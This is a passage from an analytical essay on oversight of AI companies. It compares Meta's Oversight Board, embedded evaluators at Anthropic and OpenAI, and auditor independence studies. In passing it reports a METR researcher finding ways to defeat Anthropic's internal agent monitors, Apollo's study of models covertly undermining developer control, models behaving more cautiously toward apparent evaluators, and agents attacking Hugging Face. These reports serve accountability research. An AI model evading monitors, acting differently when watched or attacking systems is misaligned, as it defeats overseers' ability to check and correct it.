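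Facebook told the Board about "cross-check", a system that gave some prominent accounts an extra internal review before the company enforced its rules against them. But the Board had no power to demand documents as a court could, so it learned the programme's scale from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in September 2021 that the system had covered at least 5.8 million users the year before. The Board then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

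### Cases decided and recommendations adopted

The Board had received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021, according to its first annual report. It decided 20 cases that year and overruled Meta in 14. This suggests that its members were willing to disagree with Meta, but it is a poor measure of how often Meta makes mistakes, because the Board deliberately chooses difficult cases. Its rulings directly settle only a tiny share of disputes, so it can affect many users only by persuading Meta to change a policy.

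In its first five years the Board made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta implemented 75 per cent of them, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Meta and the Board both track what Meta has adopted, and the Board's transparency reports distinguish changes that published information confirms from changes that Meta merely reports. This is a useful precaution, but the Board also has an interest in showing that Meta listens to it. A simple percentage also gives a better translation of a policy the same weight as a major change to it.

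One of the more important changes followed a case about a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden. In February 2024 the Board issued a binding decision that upheld Meta's choice to leave the video up. It also criticised Meta's rule on manipulated media, which covered only videos that were made with AI and showed people saying things they had not said. In response to the Board's non-binding advice, Meta agreed to label a wider range of AI-generated and altered content.

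Meta can also reject advice that would affect it more. In 2023 the Board ordered it to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. Meta had treated the Board's decision on Trump's suspension as binding, but in that case it had asked the Board to rule on the suspension.

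### Meta changes the rules

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Meta also relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender identity. Zuckerberg said earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". Many people saw the changes as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension, even though the Board had found Facebook was justified in suspending him.

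Meta did not ask the Board for an advisory opinion before making these changes, although the charter allows it to request one on any content policy. It is unclear whether executives spoke to members privately. In its first public statement, the Board welcomed Meta's decision to rethink fact-checking, but in April 2025 it rebuked the company for acting "hastily". It also urged Meta to consider the "potential adverse effects" of the overhaul, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

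Meta did not have to restore the old rules, because the Board's criticism was only advice. The Board then had to judge posts starting from the new rules, since its charter requires it to decide cases according to Meta's content policies and values. The Board also considers human rights norms, so it can read a permissive rule narrowly or recommend changing it, but it cannot restore a rule that Meta has repealed.

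The Board therefore illustrates Hobbes's argument from revision unusually clearly, because his argument from interpretation has much less force here. Meta cannot insist on its own reading of a rule in a case the Board has agreed to hear, but it can change the rule for every later case. An AI company with a similar board might have to accept a ruling that one release had broken its safety framework, but it could then amend the framework before the next one.

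In November 2025 Meta asked the Board for advice on introducing Community Notes outside the United States. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board recommended excluding countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts or approaching elections, or delaying the rollout there. The Board also doubted that the system could be Meta's main response to misinformation, because notes often appear late and many never appear. It did not tell Meta to stop the expansion. In September 2026 Meta was planning to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board again warned of risks, according to *Meta* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

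### Funding and criticism in 2026

Meta gave the trust $130 million when it founded the Board and committed another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In the spring of 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering whether to stop funding the Board. In May Meta instead added $13 million, which the Board expects to keep it running through 2028. The $13 million is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year, so the Board will presumably have to use its reserves or spend less.

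The Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced the funding in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, and wrote that Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases, request advisory opinions and respond publicly to recommendations. The Board's powers over posts did not change, but its future again depended on the company it judges. Although the Board's members are fairly secure as individuals, the institution needs Meta's approval every few years, which is the kind of dependence Hamilton wanted judges to avoid.

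So far, this does not seem to have silenced them. About a week after the funding announcement, the Board said that Meta's process for banning accounts raised "serious questions" about fairness, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). On 20 October, the Board's co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content. The co-chairs' statement did not bind Meta, since only a ruling in a case would have done so.

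### Whether the Board really constrains Meta

Critics say that Meta limits what the Board can review. In 2020 the legal scholar Evelyn Douek objected that users could initially appeal only when Facebook had removed a post, which excluded harmful posts it had left up. Facebook extended the Board's authority to those posts in 2021. But WhatsApp, Messenger and private messages on Instagram are still excluded, and the Board cannot order Meta to change the software that determines which posts people see. Evaluators chosen and paid by the AI companies they assess can face similar limits on what they examine.

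In *Oversight board facts*, Meta defends the arrangement by saying that the Board makes its own decisions "even if Meta disagrees". Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, argued in 2022 that the Board had made the company's decisions more transparent and pushed it to strengthen its policies, according to Telangana Today. He was defending his employer's project, but the new penalties after the Trump case and the labels for altered content support his argument. The Board also publishes its reasons, so outsiders can see in detail how Meta applied its rules and whether an independent panel agreed.

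The defenders have a strong case on individual posts, but Meta can obey a ruling to restore one post among billions without losing money. An AI company might lose billions of dollars if a board ruled that it could not release its best model. Meta's refusal to suspend Hun Sen and its sudden changes in January 2025 are better evidence of what happens when the stakes are higher, and in both cases Meta kept the decision for itself.

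An AI company would also need much faster rulings than the Board's. The Board can take 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Even its expedited reviews can take 30 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic now waits before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

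## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about posts, but Meta can refuse to answer the Board's questions. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried almost the opposite. They let outside researchers work inside the companies and examine unreleased models, but gave them no authority to decide whether the companies had followed their safety frameworks.

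### Amodei's proposal

In the past, outside groups tested most models shortly before release, after training had ended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can assess those risks by testing only the model.

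On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on slowing AI development. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to confirm that any slowdown was real. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact findings simply because they were unfavourable.

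Amodei also wanted evaluators to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This goes well beyond testing models, because anyone who checks whether a company has kept a commitment must decide what the commitment requires. Amodei was therefore proposing something close to an external interpreter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same day.

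Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor with a million documents, he said, gets no more done than one with none. But he also worried that auditors who had a desk and went to staff drinks would become friends with the people they were judging. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo's two concerns are hard to satisfy together, because auditors learn most from the same conversations through which they become friends with staff. A company could rotate its evaluators, but each new team would need time to understand how the company works.

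Models may also behave differently with evaluators than with other users. In August the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. If an evaluator on a company laptop looks like an employee to the model, the evaluator may get more cautious answers than other users would.

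### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on misalignment risk. The METR employees still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

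METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Without that right, readers could not tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid something embarrassing.

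Anthropic seems to have made concessions to reach these terms. Earlier in the week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters report, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff.

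METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly dispute the redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions, but SecureBio's current terms do not give it that freedom. Caution is reasonable because a detailed review of biological risks could help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic could redact the dangerous details, as it can with METR.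 Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, an executive at a security company, says that the team will spend most of its time just keeping up with what it can now read. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his prediction. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers.

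### What METR's reviews accepted and disputed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff began working inside the company. In its review of a pilot report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review as they exchanged comments. In March 2026, after reading an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence was "generally clearly represented".

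The same month, METR described a more practical test, in which one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer cannot get this kind of information from a company's report, even if the company reports honestly.

METR disagreed more seriously with Anthropic in May. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing the report's argument, and the conclusion could still be true. But Anthropic's policy relies on such arguments to show that a risk is acceptable.

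METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case rested substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, a survey of how staff used the model, and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the public report.

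According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's later review of the August Risk Report also questioned its methods but affirmed that the risk was low. By publishing a figure of 1.97 for the speed-up in AI progress, just short of Anthropic's threshold of two, METR may also have made it harder for the company to say nothing in November.

These reviews show that METR will criticise a company that chose it and that it depends on for access. However, it has mostly done so when it considered the immediate risk low or when Anthropic could respond by improving a document. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR's findings gave Anthropic a strong reason not to release its best model.

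### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. The assessors have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic, and the terms of their agreements differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with staff contacts that OpenAI selects |
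| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | One training run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

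Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, though Transluce keeps editorial control. Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused, and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

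The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned OpenAI's safeguards for internal use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. Under this agreement, Transluce could find a similar problem in an internal model and be unable to tell the public. Transluce would still give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

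Apollo will study four claims: that OpenAI's training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that demanding tests do not lead models to undermine it, that models have not tried to undermine it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

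According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company delay or weaken a finding that depends on a worried employee's account.

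Critics focused on the assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive discussion. None of the assessors can read the Slack messages OpenAI's staff send each other.

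Before OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Two other safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired made similar objections. All three may resent their former employer, but they know how it treated outside investigators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI apparently fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. Other employees may therefore be wary of talking to assessors, even where the agreements allow it.

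OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally.

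That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it does little to defend Altman's original promise, which did not mention narrow scopes or approved contacts. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, has since complained that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that report is accurate, Apollo has already needed the right it negotiated to describe publicly the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called an essential part of the agreement.

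### What the evaluators can decide

METR's job at Anthropic is to establish facts and give opinions. Since it can publish assessments of the company's practices, it could presumably write that Anthropic had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's own officer would still decide what the policy meant, and the announced terms give METR no power to delay training or a release.

OpenAI's assessors have an even smaller role in interpreting its framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as ways to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the new pilots fit that definition. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he observed that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's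 main purpose. If another dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose, none of the four would be responsible for settling it.

Transluce's findings might still lead to a halt indirectly. In 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay model releases. Transluce can take a complaint directly to that committee without going through the executives who want to release the model. But the committee has to agree with the complaint, and its members are directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

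Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports. Money is less of a concern with METR and Transluce than with Goodfire. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, only access to models and free use of them. Transluce is also unpaid, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

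An unpaid evaluator can still depend on an AI company for access to its models. METR and Apollo need the most advanced models to do their work, and only a few companies can provide them. Anthropic or OpenAI could stop cooperating when an agreement ends and choose another evaluator. A president needs cause to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, and Meta cannot remove an Oversight Board member over a ruling, but no comparable protection for these evaluators has been announced.

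### The White House Accord and a standards body

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it adds little constraint on a company determined to avoid one.

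The Accord may still have influenced what OpenAI did next. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it wrote that the pilots supported its commitment under the Accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The Accord was more useful for OpenAI to cite than the pledge, because four limited pilots can plausibly count as independent assessments but not as employee-like access.

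Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body to set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The idea dates from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted an American organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, who generally must belong to it to do business with the public, and a federal agency oversees its rules.

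A body without government oversight would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. It could still write a common definition of "significant" help or "adequate" safeguards, which no single company could change alone. But the companies could change it together, and all of them would benefit from a lenient one. They could also leave the body. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" unless somebody has the power to make companies fix what the evaluators find.

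### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many polluting factories there had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

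Their two-year trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, each factory was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, technicians measured the pollution again at a sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

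Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the readings the auditors reported fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

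The comparison is unusually convincing because factories were chosen at random to get the new system. But the researchers changed several things together, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a risk is "acceptable", while a chimney's emissions can simply be measured again.

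Gujarat's factories also had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the state regulator could punish them severely and even close them. An AI company faces no such threat from METR and might only have to publish a reply to a more honest report.

### Bank examiners who read the same rules differently

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Both arrangements place evaluators inside the company, but the comparison is misleading about their powers. Bank regulators can demand records and order a bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot remove the examiners. METR can see records, change what Anthropic does and stay inside the company only with Anthropic's consent.

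Examiners with real powers can still disagree about the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied state-chartered American banks, which state and federal agencies take turns examining on a schedule set by law. Both agencies rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). Because they examine the same bank about a year apart, the researchers could separate differences in the agencies' leniency from differences in the banks' health.

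Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners reversed some of those downgrades by raising ratings more often. Under federal examiners, banks reported worse loans and lower profits, and held more capital to absorb losses. Lenient supervision seems to have done harm, since banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government assistance in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones.

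State examiners were more lenient, it seems, because their agencies gave more weight to the local economy and some had fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the idea that the examiners hoped for jobs at the banks. An interpreter can therefore be independent of a company and still read its rules generously for its own reasons. For example, an evaluator who believes that an AI company is more responsible than its rivals might be reluctant to publish something that would hold the company back.

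Rotation made the leniency visible. If METR and another group took turns examining Anthropic, outsiders could compare their conclusions in the same way. That would require at least two groups with the same access, and so far only METR has it.

### Who should hire the referees

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that lawmakers are about to repeat Gujarat's original mistake. Several American proposals would have the government license private "independent verification organizations", which would compete to certify AI developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea, and Dean Ball has defended a version of it. Its supporters think private experts understand AI better than legislators do and can update standards faster.

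LawAI objects that the developers would usually choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. A verifier known for strictness might then lose customers to a more relaxed one, so competition could lower standards instead of raising them. LawAI would require AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay if it underestimates a danger, so it has a reason to assess the danger carefully. This would work less well for the worst catastrophes, because the losses could exceed what an insurer could pay.

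Defenders of the present arrangements reply that there is hardly anyone else to hire. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the team that built the model, and few organisations outside the companies have such people. A government that insisted on complete independence might get auditors who did not understand what they were reading. When only a few groups are qualified, a company that picks METR is making much the same choice as an impartial official would.

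The shortage of qualified evaluators is a stronger objection to random assignment than to central payment. An agency could collect a fee from every developer and use the money to pay METR or Apollo, even if no other group were qualified. It could also prevent a company from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome report. The companies are partly responsible for the shortage, because nobody can learn to audit the most advanced models without access to them, and the companies decide who gets it.

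The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill. Developers would no longer be the only ones to see unwelcome findings, but LawAI counts the bill among those under which they would typically still choose and pay the verifier.

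American states are trying different versions. Connecticut's AI law, enacted in the spring of 2026, created a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. Illinois has chosen audits, which start in 2028, so no one can tell yet whether they will be rigorous. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the verification model.

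California's SB 813 would have gone furthest in rewarding companies, by protecting them from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. LawAI reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session and expects similar proposals to return.

Under certification schemes like these, the state decides who may act as a verifier, but a company could still choose the most lenient approved verifier. In Connecticut, a certificate could save a company a lot of money in a lawsuit, so verifiers there may face more pressure to approve their customers than METR does at Anthropic, where it certifies nothing and takes no fee.
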